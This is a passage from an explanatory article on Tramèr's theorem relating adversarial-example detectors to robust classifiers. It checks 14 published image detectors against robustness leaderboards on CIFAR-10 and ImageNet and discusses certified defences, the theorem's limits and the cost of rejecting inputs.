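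The leader's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those two figures. The best classifiers of the kind Tramèr used for comparison had about 64% accuracy at 8/255 and 88.5% on clean images, so 79% at 4/255 was roughly 60% of the way from the lower figure to the higher. If the same proportion holds for today's leader, its accuracy at 4/255 would be about 86%. On this rough estimate, the detector in the example would still imply a new record, but by 4 points instead of 11. That margin is weak grounds for calling the claim implausible, especially as a classifier trained for the smaller budget might do better.

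A detector tested at 16/255 can be compared with the leaderboard directly, because half of that budget is the leaderboard's own 8/255. RADAR, the detector retrained on adaptive attacks, was tested at 16/255, and at most 6% of attacks succeeded when it flagged 5% of clean images. If its CIFAR-10 classifier classifies 92% of clean images correctly, the robust accuracy with detection is at least 100% − 5% − 6% − 8% = 81%. This would imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than 7 points above the record. If the true attack success rate is 17%, the highest that RADAR's inventors measured at any budget, the figure falls to 70%, which is below the record and therefore plausible.

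The verifier from *Learning to Verify* raises no such suspicion. More than half of the adaptive attacks on it succeeded at 8/255, so its results imply a classifier with less than 45% robust accuracy at 4/255, far below the record.

Bartoldson and colleagues provide a second limit. They measured how robust accuracy grows with classifier size and with the amount and quality of training data, and they project that it will level off near 90% at 8/255. In a small study, people disagreed with the original label for about 10% of attacked images because the attack had changed what the picture showed. A detector with robust accuracy above 90% at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier more accurate at 8/255 than people appear to be.

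### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier better than the best known. For nine of these, the gap was at least 11 percentage points on at least one dataset. For the other three, it was 2 to 7 points, though the true gaps may be larger because adding the three error rates can overstate the risk.

The table shows the claims for $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and three of those on ImageNet, alongside a comparison for 2026. The comparison relies on a classifier's robust accuracy being unable to rise as the budget grows. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones and includes robust accuracies of up to 64% at 4/255.

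| Inventors of the detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier, 2022 | Best listed classifier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% | 74% to 95% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% | 74% to 95% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% | at most 74% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% | at most 74% |
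| Ma and Liu | ImageNet, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% | 64% to 84% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% | 64% to 84% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% | at most 64% |

Ma and Liu's ImageNet result may now be achievable, but their CIFAR-10 result and the results of Lee, Li, and Hendrycks and Gimpel are still higher than any on the lists.

Only Roth's and Jha's detectors passed the check. Other researchers had already broken Roth's detector by the time of the survey, so a plausible number can still be wrong.

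Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but an adaptive test can produce implausible results too. A detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ budget of 4, while flagging at most 20% of clean images. With a 5% error rate on clean images, that implies a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 56% at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 3 with a real 8, which a detector has no basis for flagging.

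Certified defences offer a fairer test of the theorem because they come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr found a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Adding a detector therefore roughly doubled the budget the defence could withstand at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

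### Why implausible doesn't mean false

The new classifier is far too slow to use. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so an exhaustive search would cover about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient search is faster but may miss a suitable image. A detector could therefore be as good as reported even if nobody can build an equally robust classifier that runs in reasonable time.

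Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn unlimited computing time into robustness. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can already reach a robust accuracy of 100% on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does much worse on new ones. The classifier in the theorem needs no more data than the detector did, so it would be a breakthrough even though it is slow. Tramèr bases this judgment on experience, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

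*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives some reason for caution about that argument. It constructs tasks on which a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof rests on cryptographic assumptions, and the tasks are artificial, with questions that can have many valid answers. The result shows that extra computing time can sometimes improve robustness, but it doesn't make any of the 14 image detectors more credible.

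The theorem also applies only to the worst case, in which the attacker finds any weakness that exists. A report that a detector catches 95% of PGD examples from attackers unaware of it may be correct without implying that a robust classifier exists. Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance, as the detector's inventors would have to do to claim that it is secure.

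The proof also requires the distance to obey the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two small patches in opposite corners don't form one patch of twice the size, so this measure breaks the inequality and the proof doesn't cover patch attacks.

### When rejection has a cost

Robust risk with detection does not penalise a system for rejecting an altered image, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a person may need to take over if a self-driving car rejects a barely altered speed-limit sign. One MNIST detector had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at a budget of 0.4 and rejected under 2% of clean digits. But changes of at most 0.02, about five grey levels, were enough to make it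 reject 99.3% of the digits.

Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction $\alpha$ of the budget, and plot the error for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They also extend Tramèr's converse, for problems with two labels. If the system rejects inputs that lie within $\delta\epsilon$ of a change of label, its error is at most the classifier's robust risk at a budget of

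$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

The best choice is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\epsilon' = (1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. With a budget of 8/255, a classifier robust at 4/255 is enough if rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error ($\alpha = 0$). If rejecting inputs perturbed by up to half the budget counts as an error, the classifier must be robust at 6/255. If every rejection counts, it must be robust at 8/255, and the option to reject no longer helps.

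Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the converse to build a defence in *Two Heads are Better than One*. They use PGD to look for a nearby image with a different label and reject the input if they find one. This is fast, but PGD can miss such an image, so the guarantee no longer holds. They also retrain the classifier on the incoming images, without knowing the correct labels. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their system had a robust accuracy of 73.9%, below Tramèr's 79%. They call the 79% a theoretical upper bound, but it was only the best result known at the time, and the theorem assumes a system that doesn't change in response to its inputs.

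Their results leave it unclear how much rejection helps apart from the retraining. An adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 44.8%, and adding rejection raised it to 63.4% in one experiment. In another experiment, an adversarially trained classifier with rejection had a robust accuracy of only 45.8% against the strongest attack. Rejection could therefore add anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points.
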